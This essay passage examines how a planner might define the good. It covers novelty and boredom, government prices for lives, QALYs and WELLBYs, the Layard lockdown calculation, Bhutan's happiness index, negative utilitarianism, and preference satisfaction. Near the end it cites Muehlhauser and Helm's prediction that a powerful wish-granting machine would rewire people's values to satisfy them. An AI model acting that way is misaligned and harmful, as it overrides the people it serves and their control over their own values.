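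Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mind trying to maximize its pleasure already knows how to have an hour worth 9. An hour spent searching is worth only 5, but has a one in ten chance of revealing a pleasure worth 9.5 an hour, which the mind can then repeat. Searching gives up 4 units of pleasure now for an expected gain of 0.05 units in every later hour, so it is worthwhile only with more than 81 hours left, including the hour of searching. The mind therefore searches until it finds the better pleasure or has 81 hours left, and then repeats the best hour it knows. If 9.5 is the most it can feel, it has no reason to search again after finding that pleasure, however much time it has left.

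Yudkowsky imagines aliens without our kind of boredom who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game over and over, perhaps leaving unconscious machines to look for a better one. They might even reduce themselves to "orgasmium", which is much the same as hedonium. Changing the colour of a few pixels each time would not make the game new, because he counts an activity as new only if it gives the mind an insight it did not already have. He makes exceptions for breathing, which we cannot avoid repeating, and thinking, which is always the same activity but has endlessly varied results.

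His argument is good evidence that a planner who values only pleasure would not preserve novelty for long, but it does not show that repetition is bad. Yudkowsky calls novelty a "human terminal value", something people want for its own sake, and Silverstein's distinction between what we care about and what makes our lives better applies to that claim too. Readers also doubted that everyone wants novelty. One commenter pointed to people who are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and another to people who have played Mario Kart thousands of times and still have fun. A third saw no reason not to become orgasmium once we had dealt with everyone else's suffering.

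Yudkowsky's own definition also suggests that the good may be learning rather than novelty. A screen of random dots shows a new pattern many times a second, but no one would want to spend a life watching it. We might miss discovery in a repeated life without valuing novelty in itself.

### Curing boredom

A planner might reply that if repetition bores people, it can remove the boredom and leave the repetition. This reply works if novelty is good only because it relieves boredom, just as people cured of headaches would no longer need aspirin for them.

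Williams's answer was that boredom can be a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to the poverty of a person's relation to her surroundings. If so, making Elina Makropulos cheerful would remove her boredom but leave her relation to her surroundings as poor as before.

But boredom can be a false alarm. It presumably evolved because it pushed our ancestors to explore, which led them to food and mates, and people may still feel it when they have nothing left to find. Removing it selectively also seems harmless in many cases. We don't pity a couple who never tire of each other's company, or a nurse who finds each ordinary shift absorbing. The planner's cure is therefore objectionable only if boredom is a sign of something actually wrong with people's lives.

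We can test whether novelty is good in itself by imagining two residents whose lives are equally long, equally happy and free of boredom. One lives the same perfect day 30,000 times and forgets it each night. The other has 30,000 different days. Most people would probably choose the varied life, and relief from boredom cannot be the reason. But as with the experience machine, they give up nothing by choosing it, so their choice may reflect only a slight suspicion that variety matters. The varied life also contains memory, learning and friendships that develop. If both residents had those, many people would care much less whether the rest of their days varied.

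### Interest and purpose in Deep Utopia

Bostrom considers the same cure in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about a "solved world" in which machines can do everything people now do for a practical reason. People in such a world would not need to work, to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge into their brains. Bostrom does not expect them to feel bored, since the same technology could make them find anything fascinating, but he asks whether their lives could still be objectively boring.

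He finds that the answer depends on the scale at which we look for interest. If an interesting life needs great discoveries, these will run out, but they are already scarce for adults. An infant learns that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them, and few of us will ever learn anything as important again. If small novelties are enough, such as a new song or conversation, a solved world could supply them for a very long time. The scarcity of great discoveries in adult life today weakens the complaint against Utopia, because anyone who says its residents would make too few must say the same about nearly everyone now alive.

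Bostrom suggests that, to have a purpose, people could take on goals that rule out the technological shortcut, as Suits's players do, or even have technology give them a strong desire for such a goal. Other purposes might survive without anyone inventing them. A woman who has promised to sing at a friend's wedding cannot send a machine, because she promised to do the singing herself. Traditions can work the same way when it matters that the descendants perform the ritual.

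Critics can object that a purpose people adopt just to have one is a poor substitute for a real one. This has some force, particularly when a machine has installed the desire, but many people took up a sport or joined a choir because they wanted something to do, and came to care about it in the ordinary way. A better objection is that Bostrom's natural purposes depend on other people who are free to disappoint us. A singer has a reason to turn up to choir because her friend would mind if she didn't, and a planner who eliminated the friend's disappointment would also eliminate much of that reason.

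### Who wants an interesting life?

Psychologists have tried to find out how many people would put an interesting life ahead of a happy one. Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire*, define a psychologically rich life by "a variety of interesting and perspective-changing experiences". They wrote 82 statements and reduced them to 36, then asked 203 American students to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and to do so again two weeks later. They also collected ratings from people who knew the students, and tested the questionnaire on other groups in the United States and India.

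The same article reports a survey of 3,728 people in nine countries, who had to choose between a happy, a meaningful and a psychologically rich life. Between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent of people in each country chose the happy life, which the researchers described as one of comfort, enjoyment and stability. The rich life attracted 16.8 per cent in Germany and 6.7 per cent in Singapore. Quartz gives about 16 per cent for Japan, Korea and India. The United States, Norway, Portugal and Angola fell between Singapore and those three countries. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* (Wirz, Eden and colleagues, 2025) puts the average at 14 per cent. It also says that the meaningful life came second in every country, but in Korea 14.2 per cent chose it, slightly fewer than chose the rich one.

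We cannot learn from a forced choice whether psychological richness is good in itself, because people may choose an interesting life expecting to enjoy it, or choose happiness while still wanting plenty of interest. As for regrets, about 28 per cent of 1,611 American adults said that undoing their greatest one would have made their lives psychologically richer, rather than happier or more meaningful, and Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life* reports 35 per cent for Koreans. There is also some evidence that psychologically rich lives are not simply more pleasant, since grief was among the emotions that best distinguished them in two studies by Oishi and Cha (2026).

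The psychologist Todd Kashdan is sceptical. In *Psychological Richness*, he describes a draft paper, not yet peer-reviewed, that reanalysed the original data and found four or five loosely related factors where the questionnaire was supposed to measure one. According to the draft, supporters also wrongly move from "some people value richness" to "richness would benefit everyone". If an adventurer values upheaval, that is little evidence that it would be good for a monk who has thought hard about his life and wants every day to be the same.

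That criticism is sound, and it would also apply to a planner who forced novelty on the monk. The draft's further objection is that starvation or a war zone would count as good if it changed someone's outlook. This objection is weaker, because an experience can be enriching in one respect and still be terrible overall, as people who have lived through wars sometimes say.

### One more life like the last

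Valuing novelty within a life does not settle whether variety across lives matters, because either can exist without the other. The monk's life has little novelty, but he may live in a city where no two people live alike. A planner could also give every resident an identical, thrilling life.

Suppose the planner adds a second person whose happy life is identical to the first person's. Some philosophers doubt that there would then be two sets of experiences. Bostrom argued in "Quantity of Experience" (2006) that two brains in exactly the same state produce twice as much experience as one. If he is right, the second life is as good for the second person as the first life is for the first person. It would be very odd to deny this, because a doctor would then need to check whether her patient had an exact duplicate on a distant planet before deciding how much an anaesthetic would help.

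The second life might still add less to the world. If exact copies added nothing, a planner making hedonium could stop after one unit. But it could also get around this rule by making each unit trivially different, like the video game with recoloured pixels, so the rule would have to discount near copies too. The doctor's patient would then matter less because many other people had led lives much like his.

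It is more plausible to count every life fully and treat variety as an additional good. Suppose the planner can fill the town with 1,000 copies of its happiest possible resident, at a level of 9.5, or with 1,000 different people at 9.3. The town of copies has 200 more points of happiness. Someone who prefers the varied town must think variety is worth more than those 200 points, even though it makes nobody there better off if it is a good of the world and not of anyone's life. Many philosophers reject goods of this kind. Others compare the varied town to a library of 1,000 different books, which they feel sure is better than one with 1,000 copies of the best novel. But a library exists for its readers, and a book is not harmed by being burned.

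## How do governments weigh lives against happiness?

Real governments, like the imaginary planners discussed so far, must decide how much safety to buy and what to give up for it. Several use written measures of the good, and none of these has drugged its people into contentment or shut them indoors for life. One reason is that their measures put a finite price on risk, whereas Williamson's humanoids gave protecting life absolute priority. The other reasons have more to do with limits on what officials may do than with the measures themselves.

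### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount that a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay 50 dollars to remove it. Together they would pay 5 million dollars to prevent what is, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is 5 million dollars. Nobody in the group has put a price on their own life, and someone who would pay 50 dollars to remove a tiny risk might pay everything she has to escape certain death.

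British officials call the same quantity the value of a prevented fatality. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's guide to comparing the costs and benefits of government proposals, explains that it is the value of a small change in risk, "not the value of a life", and that leaving it out would in effect treat safety as worthless. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* puts the average cost of a road death at £2,411,659 (in 2023 prices, despite the title). About two-thirds of the casualty cost of fatal collisions is for pain, grief and suffering, and nearly all the rest is for lost output.

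The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at 13.2 million dollars in 2023 prices, more than four times the British figure at that year's exchange rate. Americans' higher incomes explain only part of the gap. American agencies rely heavily on the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, while the British figure comes from surveys that ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* reports that the British method has not changed since 1997.

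A planner who puts any finite value on a life can weigh drownings against the benefits of swimming. In the hypothetical country where one of half a million swimmers drowns each year, a planner using the British figure would count that death as a loss of about £2.4 million, or £4.80 per swimmer. If a year's swimming is worth more than that to the average swimmer, the planner would keep the pools open.

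### Years of health and years of happiness

If every death has the same price, preventing a 25-year-old's death is worth as much as preventing a 90-year-old's. Health economists usually count years instead. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in perfect health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. A policy that gives two people an extra year each at half of full quality produces one QALY.

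The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) describes how, in November 2024, the British health department used QALYs to assess raising the legal age for buying tobacco. The department valued the health benefits at £417 million, or roughly 6,000 QALYs at £70,000 each. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the health service in England should offer, has long used a lower figure of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY because it has a fixed budget. In December 2025 the government announced that NICE's range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of an agreement on medicines with the United States.

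The most serious complaint about QALYs concerns disabled people. Suppose two people need the same operation to live for another ten years. One would be in perfect health, and the other would use a wheelchair, which the people surveyed rate at 0.7 of full quality. The operation then yields ten QALYs for the first person and seven for the second, so a planner who maximizes QALYs and can provide only one operation would always let the wheelchair user die. Partly because of this objection, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, to use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage.

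QALYs also leave out causes of misery that don't make people ill. A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommends £13,000 per WELLBY, so a programme that raises its participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points is worth £2,600 a year per participant. The Treasury set the lower end of its range of values for a WELLBY to match the value of a QALY as closely as possible, and took the upper end from research on what people would pay for greater satisfaction.

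| Measure | Used by | Value | Price year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road death prevented | British government | £2.41 million | 2023 |
| One death prevented | US Department of Transportation | $13.2 million | 2023 |
| One death prevented | US Environmental Protection Agency | $7.4 million, before updating for inflation and income | 2006 |
| One QALY | British government | £70,000 | 2020/21 |
| One WELLBY | British government | £13,000 (range £10,000–£16,000) | 2019 |

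The Treasury drastically shortened *The Green Book* in February 2026 but left these methods in place. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she pointed to the existing 2021 guidance and announced no new version.

Governments cannot simply replace the older measures with WELLBYs. A new crash barrier that reduces a driver's risk of death by one in a million will not change how satisfied she says she is, and the Treasury advises against using satisfaction data for such cases. Where both methods work, they can give different values. When Anglian Water estimated the harm from sewage flooding a customer's home, the effect on life satisfaction came to £145,220 at the Treasury's price, while customers' answers about a hypothetical flood implied a value of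 £101,500.

### When to end a lockdown

In April 2020, *When to Release the Lockdown?* (Layard, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used WELLBYs to weigh deaths from COVID-19 against the other effects of Britain's first lockdown. It compared ending the lockdown at the start of each month with ending it a month later.

They assumed that 150,000 people would die if the lockdown ended on 1 May, and at most 5,000 if it ended on 1 September, when the country would be able to test people and trace their contacts. If the number of deaths fell evenly between those dates, each month of delay would save about 35,000 lives. They assumed that these people would have lived another six years on average, and counted each year as 7.5 WELLBYs because average life satisfaction in Britain was about 7.5. The lives saved by a month's delay were therefore worth 35,000 × 6 × 7.5, or 1,575,000 WELLBYs.

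To estimate the gains from ending the lockdown on 1 May instead of 1 June, they took from earlier research that a 1 per cent rise in income raises life satisfaction by 0.002 points. Ending it earlier would save 3.7 per cent of a year's income, which for 65 million people came to about 480,000 WELLBYs. The reduction in unemployment was worth even more, at 790,000 WELLBYs. They estimated that a year of unemployment lowers the unemployed person's wellbeing by 0.7 WELLBYs, on top of the effect of the lost income, and lowers everyone else's by 2.1 WELLBYs in total, because it makes people with jobs afraid of losing them. There were smaller gains from mental health, schooling and confidence in the government, and smaller losses from road deaths, commuting and pollution.

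| Thousands of WELLBYs, compared with waiting a month | 1 May | 1 June | 1 July | 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from ending the lockdown | 1,610 | 1,890 | 2,210 | 2,510 |
| Deaths from COVID-19 | −1,580 | −1,580 | −1,580 | −1,580 |
| Other losses | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Net | −270 | 10 | 330 | 630 |

Over June as a whole, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, so the best date was around the middle of the month. Layard and colleagues gave no margins of error, stressed that their numbers were illustrative, and invited readers to substitute their own.

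Small changes in the assumptions can change the answer. If the people who died would have lived five more years instead of six, the case for continuing the lockdown through May almost disappears. Changing the neutral point, which also decided whether the happiness planner would guard the invented town, has a stronger effect. Layard and colleagues mention evidence that people consider a life at a satisfaction of 2 not worth living. A year at 7.5 would then be worth only 5.5 WELLBYs, and ending the lockdown on 1 May would beat waiting by about 150,000. They kept 7.5 because they wanted to give adequate weight to death, which is a moral reason rather than an empirical one.

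The result is most sensitive to how much happiness people gain from extra income. For someone who earns £20,000, an extra 1 per cent is £200 and yields 0.002 points, so offsetting the loss of 7.5 WELLBYs takes £750,000. The paper therefore values a year of life at more than ten times the government's price for a QALY. The income at stake in May was about £81 billion. At the £13,000 per WELLBY that the Treasury adopted a year later, that income is equivalent to 6.3 million WELLBYs, four times the value of the lives that a further month of lockdown would save, so a planner using that price would have ended the lockdown immediately.

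Layard and colleagues defend their high price by pointing out that the low ones would have ruled out any lockdown. At £25,000 per QALY, preventing 250,000 deaths was worth less than £40 billion, under 2 per cent of a year's national income, and the lockdown cost far more. Since the public supported it, they conclude that the public values life more highly than NICE does. But people may have supported the lockdown because they were frightened, did not know what it would cost, or felt a duty to the old. And if a policy's popularity sets the price of life, the calculation can never show that a popular policy is a mistake. The Treasury now warns that its values for lives and QALYs are not meant for emergencies.

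*Miles Kimball's Discussion of "When to Release the Lockdown"* praises both the transparency of the paper, by Layard and colleagues, and a critique by the economist Paul Frijters, who thought the paper too favourable to lockdowns. But in other respects the paper arguably made lockdowns look worse than they were. Layard and colleagues attributed the whole loss of income to the lockdown, although many customers would have stayed at home during a second wave even without one. They also left out the economic benefit of avoiding that wave because they thought a second lockdown would be politically difficult, though England began one in November 2020.

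Despite these faults, the paper does count loneliness, lost work and closed schools, and readers who disagree with its answer can see which number to dispute.

### Bhutan's thresholds

Every additional WELLBY is worth as much as the last, however satisfied people already are. Bhutan has a measure that stops counting improvements beyond a certain point. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck declared in the 1970s that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross national product, and the Centre for Bhutan Studies later turned the idea into an index. It covers nine equally weighted domains: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, cultural diversity and resilience, good governance, community vitality, ecological diversity and resilience, and living standards. The choice of domains partly reflects a Buddhist kingdom's ideal of happiness, which people elsewhere may not share.

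The domains contain 33 indicators, each with a threshold for having enough. For schooling it is six years, so a seventh year adds nothing to the score, though it may do the pupil a lot of good. A person who has enough in 66 per cent of the weighted indicators counts as happy. The index is then

GNH = H + (1 − H) × S

where H is the share of people who count as happy and S is the average share of indicators in which everyone else has enough. In 2022, 48.1 per cent of Bhutanese counted as happy and the index stood at 0.781. It can never exceed 1.

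Because anyone who passes the threshold for counting as happy adds a full 1 to the total, a planner with a small budget would help people just below it and neglect those at the bottom. Someone with enough in 60 per cent of the indicators adds 0.60, so raising her to 67 per cent gains 0.40. Raising a much worse-off person from 10 to 40 per cent gains only 0.30.

The index also covers only people who are in the country to answer the survey. In the early 1990s, well before the index existed, Bhutan drove out a large part of its Nepali-speaking minority, the Lhotshampa, and more than 100,000 refugees ended up in camps in Nepal. A survey of the people who remained could not have measured what the refugees lost.

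### What keeps governments from the extremes

Officials mostly use these prices to choose between modest alternatives, such as two designs for a junction. The surveys covered what people would pay for slightly safer roads, not whether they would give up roads. Within such a narrow range, as with the clean water supply in the invented town, almost any definition of the good leads to sensible choices.

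British officials are also not allowed to decide by the total alone. Ministers set the objectives, and an option that fails to meet them cannot count as good value however high it scores. Officials must then consider the costs and benefits they cannot price, the risks, the effect on public finances, and who gains and loses. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that departments were still giving too much weight to the ratio of benefits to costs. Under the new edition of the Green Book, departments should not reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below some threshold, and even a proposal with a ratio below one may be worth having. These rules make it hard for any single measure to dominate decisions, but they also make it easier for ministers to justify what they already wanted to do.

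Some legal duties are weaker than they sound. The public sector equality duty, for example, requires officials to have "due regard" to equality, so they must consider it but need not achieve it. Rights enforced by courts are stronger. A doctor in England may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however many QALYs the operation would yield. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits of 10 and 25 people at religious services in the areas worst affected by COVID-19. The majority held that the state had probably violated worshippers' freedom of religion by treating churches and synagogues worse than shops, and did not weigh the worshippers' satisfaction against the expected deaths.

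### A stronger planner with the same formula

A critic can object that governments avoid the extremes because they are weak, divided and bound by law, and that a planner without those constraints would follow the same formula to the extremes.

The objection mostly fails for the enclosure. Banning all 3,000 dangerous activities in the hypothetical country added about one year to the average life. That year is worth 7.5 WELLBYs, enough to offset a drop in satisfaction of only about 0.09 points over an 80-year life, and the satisfaction of people who had lost everything they enjoyed would surely drop further. Giving the planner more power does not change this comparison, though a planner that counted WELLBYs might still restrict people more than they would like, as in the guarded town.

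An exchange rate between happiness and life gives no protection against the drug, which raises happiness without shortening life. A sum of WELLBYs is essentially the last column of the invented town's table, where the drugged town scored highest. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a harmless drug that raised the life satisfaction of 65 million people from 7.5 to 9.5 would be worth £1.69 trillion a year, about three-quarters of Britain's national income in 2019.

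Defenders of the WELLBY can reply that it measures satisfaction with life, not mood, and that people on soma might not rate their lives highly. That is a fair point, but a powerful planner could change people's standards as well as their moods, as Hibbard came to accept about his own proposal. Defenders can also reply that the £13,000 figure comes from small changes and does not apply to a two-point rise across a whole country. This seems right, and it means that the Treasury has not recommended soma. But it also means that the Treasury's formula is a guide to small improvements and does not define the best world, so governments' good record with it is little evidence of what would happen if someone maximised it.

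Measures based on what people would pay handle this case better. If residents would pay a lot to keep the drug out of their water, that counts as a cost of the scheme, whereas satisfaction data collected after they had taken the drug would show only how content they were. The Treasury does not expect the two methods to agree unless people's stated preferences match what would make them most satisfied, and the drugged town is an extreme mismatch.

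Bhutan's happiness index has a maximum score of 1, at which a planner could stop. A drug alone would not achieve that score, because it could not supply schooling or clean rivers. But a person counts as happy with enough in only six of the nine domains, so a planner could still score 1 by eliminating good governance, community vitality and cultural diversity and providing enough of the other six to everyone.

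### Gaming the answers

Stutzer's worry that officials would manipulate measures of well-being applies to the WELLBY, which a small change to a survey could distort. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives about 0.6 points lower when Gallup's interviewers asked them about politics first. At the Treasury's price, moving the political questions to the end of the interview would look like a benefit of £7,800 per person per year.

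Survey respondents also have motives that can affect their answers. Residents would have a reason to report dissatisfaction if it brought their town more money, and a mayor who received a bonus when residents were satisfied would have a reason to coach them. The Treasury already treats willingness-to-pay surveys with suspicion when respondents can guess which policy their answers will influence. Its satisfaction figures are less vulnerable to this problem because interviewers ask people about their lives in general, and analysts estimate a policy's effect afterwards. That protection would weaken if governments began to allocate budgets by the WELLBY, because respondents and officials would have more to gain from particular answers.

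In their lockdown calculation, Layard and colleagues counted a loss of confidence in the government as a loss of well-being. They found that people who had this confidence rated their lives about half a point higher than people who did not, but this may be because contented people are more trusting. Even if trust does make people happier, a planner using the same calculation would gain as much from propaganda that made people trust a bad government as from governing well.

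## Would preventing suffering or granting wishes do better?

The drugged town and the guarded town both result from pursuing a good aim too far. Preventing suffering seems a more modest aim, because a planner could stop once nobody suffered. Granting people's wishes seems safer still, because people would decide what was good for them.

### The ruler with the painless weapon

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper suggested replacing the aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (Toby Ord, 2013) quotes his argument that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while nothing similar calls on us to increase the happiness of a man who is doing well anyway. Popper adds that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. NPTEL's *Module 6*, part of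 an Indian university course, also quotes a political reason. Popper thought the happiness principle could easily become "an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship", so he wanted governments to fight misery and leave happiness mostly to private initiative.

*Negative Utilitarianism* (R. N. Smart, 1958) imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer if they live on, so a ruler whose only aim is to minimise suffering has a duty to use the weapon. Smart argued that, by the same reasoning, painless murder would benefit the victim, mourners would be irrational to grieve, and the state could issue licences to kill as long as this caused no disorder. Even a painful murder would usually benefit the victim, because the toothache and illness ahead of him would outweigh the brief pain of a dagger in his back.

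Instead of emptying the invented town, a planner might be able to prevent all suffering there with a perfect painkiller. The town would then score as well as an empty one, so a planner that cared only about preventing suffering would be indifferent between them. If it used happiness to break ties, it would keep the people, but only if it were certain that none of them would ever feel pain again. Even one minor pain in a thousand years would make the empty town score better.

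According to Ord, Popper answered that R. N. Smart's conclusion probably would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside two others, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. In *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), J. J. C. Smart agrees that a charitable reader should not interpret Popper as his brother R. N. Smart did. But this defence works only because Popper was not defining the good. R. N. Smart had already considered the two extra rules and thought they would not stop a ruler who took the rule about suffering seriously. He argued that the case against even benevolent tyranny is that it leads to misery in the long run, and once the weapon had been used, no one would be left to suffer.

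A constraint against killing would stop the ruler from using the weapon, but the planner would still rank the empty world first. If a comet were about to destroy the earth painlessly, the planner would have no reason to deflect it. Anyone who thinks the comet would be a catastrophe has to reject this definition of the good as well as the killing.

Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) changes the definition instead. According to its abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*, he wants to reduce the frustration of two needs: the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". Killing people against their will clearly frustrates the second need. But an empty world contains no frustrated needs of either kind, so a planner that minimised the total would still prefer it. Häyry avoids this by deferring any case in which helping some people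 would frustrate others to a fuller ethical analysis. That protects people, but the planner can no longer work from the definition alone.

### How much suffering can happiness outweigh?

A less drastic change is to count happiness too, but give suffering more weight. The planner could score a future as

H − w × S

where H is happiness, S is suffering and w is a weight greater than 1. Suppose that humanity's future holds 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering. With a weight of 2 the future scores 40, so the planner leaves the weapon alone. With a weight of 4 it scores −20, and the planner uses it. Weighting therefore makes the decision depend on how good life is, which is also true of ordinary utilitarianism, where the weight is 1.

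Ord objects that giving suffering extra weight can make everyone worse off. In his example, each person would accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness, where the units measure how much each affects that person's own well-being. Everyone gains from the exchange, but a planner that gives suffering a weight of 3 scores it at −5 and has to prevent it. Such a planner would stop people from going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time.

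A defender could answer Ord's example by giving suffering extra weight only when one person suffers for another's happiness, which was Popper's main concern. But this may give priority to people who are badly off rather than to suffering. To test this, Ord asks whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Many people would help the wretched person, even though this doesn't reduce suffering.

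Others hold that happiness can outweigh small pains but never the worst ones. The philosopher David Pearce writes that no amount of fun could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Ord replies by imagining a hundred levels of pain between a pinprick and extreme agony, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is at most ten times as bad as the one below it, agony is at most 10¹⁰⁰ times as bad as a pinprick, which is enormous but finite. So if a happy year can outweigh a pinprick, enough happy years can outweigh agony, provided that extra happiness keeps adding value. To resist this, Pearce must say that at some point a barely noticeable increase in pain makes it infinitely worse, or that happiness eventually stops adding much.

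Either claim is odd, though some people will find it less odd than the idea that enough pleasant afternoons could make up for a death camp. But the threshold does little to restrain Smart's ruler. If humanity survives for long, somebody will almost certainly suffer beyond the threshold, and the ruler must use the weapon unless it can prevent that suffering in another way.

### Killing and replacing everyone

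Critics of negative utilitarianism often prefer ordinary utilitarianism, which would not require destroying a happy world. In *The world destruction argument*, Simon Knutsson (2019) replies that ordinary utilitarianism would also require killing everyone if they could be replaced with beings who had more well-being in total. In one of his cases, the victims live in a paradise without suffering, and their replacements are only slightly better off.

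Suppose that humanity's future again holds 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and that the replacements would have 200 and 120. An ordinary utilitarian planner would replace everyone, because happiness minus suffering would rise from 70 to 80. A planner that minimises suffering would refuse, because suffering would quadruple, but it would prefer an empty world to either future.

Knutsson thinks the replacement is the more objectionable killing. We are most willing to accept killing when it prevents something terrible, as when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder, and extra happiness for new beings seems a much weaker excuse. He also doubts that ordinary utilitarians can dismiss his case as unrealistic. Negative utilitarians can also call the weapon case unrealistic, since killing all humans might leave room for more suffering wild animals, and a new species that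 suffers could evolve even on a dead planet.

This comparison is fair within limits, but someone who finds both killings monstrous has a reason to reject both theories. The parallel also fails for utilitarians who accept Narveson's slogan about making people happy, since they see no value in creating the replacements. Only negative utilitarianism treats an empty world as perfect. Knutsson does not mind this, because he denies that any experience is better than neutral. He writes that even his major accomplishments have mainly brought relief. Most people would describe their best days differently, so they would think the empty world lacks something good.

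### Why granting wishes looks safer

*Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* (2002) also criticizes negative utilitarianism. It finds no way of ranking pain above pleasure that would work as a theory of benevolence, but argues that two versions based on preferences deserve further study. A simpler reason for a planner to use preferences is that most people want neither the drug nor the enclosure, so a planner that grants wishes would not impose either on them. Anyone who refused the experience machine would stay outside it. Aurora would keep her stove, and the monk could keep repeating the same day without anyone having to decide whether novelty is good in itself.

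All this assumes that people's wishes stay as they are. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone offering to improve your life by addicting you to a drug. You would wake each morning with an extremely strong wish for an injection. The wish is not pleasant, and it is painful only if it goes unmet. The injection gives no pleasure. You would always have plenty of the drug, so every morning you would get something you badly want. If a life goes better the more strong wishes it satisfies, you should accept, but Parfit expected almost everyone to decline.

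A planner can raise its score by adding wishes that are easy to grant, as in Parfit's example, or by removing wishes that are hard to grant. Suppose a resident has ten wishes a day, each of strength 5, and six come true. If the planner subtracts unsatisfied wishes from satisfied ones, the resident scores 30 − 20, or 10. Giving her a craving of strength 20 that the planner always satisfies would raise her score to 30. Erasing her four unsatisfied wishes would also raise it to 30, and doing both would raise it to 50.

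She would presumably object, but this planner counts her objection as just one more wish. The two changes together gain 40 a day, so they make up for an objection of strength 10,000 in 250 days.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, predict that a very powerful machine that aims to grant people's wishes would probably rewire people to be fully satisfied while lying quietly on the ground. That would take less effort than building a world to suit everyone's present wishes, which may be impossible because wishes can conflict. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will always prefer something other than what she has, and two runners cannot both win the same race. Rewiring people would remove both problems. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warns against a machine that "ensures that our values are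 fulfilled by changing our values".

### People who learn to want little

People's wishes can also shrink to fit their circumstances without a planner's involvement, which makes the wishes easier to satisfy. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

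The economist Amartya Sen pointed to a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only about one in forty said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of widowers. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They showed no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Then they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

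A planner that minimised unsatisfied wishes would not have run that programme, because the programme created new demands that were expensive to meet. If the planner had found the women already content, it would have gone instead to a richer town where people had more complaints.

The philosopher H. E. Baber objects that we often misread such cases. A woman who accepts low pay may prefer it to no pay without preferring it to a fair wage. If so, her wish for a fair wage is still unsatisfied, and a planner that asked the right question would discover it. This is a good answer for people who settle for less than they want, but it doesn't help with someone who has never imagined anything better or has stopped wanting it.

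Adapting is not always bad, either. A middle-aged man who gives up hoping to play football for his country is probably better off. Elster distinguished between changing one's wishes deliberately and having them change unnoticed. But a planner that discounted only the unnoticed changes would have to judge wishes by how they were formed. It would then need a standard for which ways of forming wishes are acceptable, and it could not get that standard from people's wishes alone.

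### Counting only present wishes

A planner that counted only the wishes people have now would gain nothing by giving them a craving tomorrow, and it would count in full their present objection to being rewired. This solves the problem of Parfit's drug. But people also change their minds on their own. The American philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a six-year-old who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the planner fixed its list of wishes when the boy was six, it would put him on the ride 44 years later, even if he no longer wanted to go. It would also ignore the wishes of everyone born after it made the list.

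The planner could update the list of wishes every year. But if it cares about next year's score, it can raise that score by shaping what people will wish for. To avoid this, it would have to serve this year's list wholeheartedly while ignoring how well it would do on the next. Present wishes would also have been no guide to what was good for the women in Andhra Pradesh before the programme, because they already wished for too little.

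Parfit suggested counting people's preferences about their whole lives, or large parts of them, instead of adding up every wish. Most of us would prefer a life without the addiction, and that preference outweighs any number of injections we would enjoy getting. This is a better way to count, but a planner could shape these larger preferences too, as the World State does with its Epsilons, who are content with their whole lives as well as with each day.

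### Counting only informed wishes

A thirsty person may reach for a glass without knowing that it contains poison. To exclude such mistaken wishes, several philosophers count only the wishes people would have if they were better informed. Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The economist John Harsanyi counted the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. The philosopher Peter Railton added that the informed person should ask what to want for their actual self. For example, someone who knew everything would not want to read an encyclopedia, but might want their ignorant self to read one.

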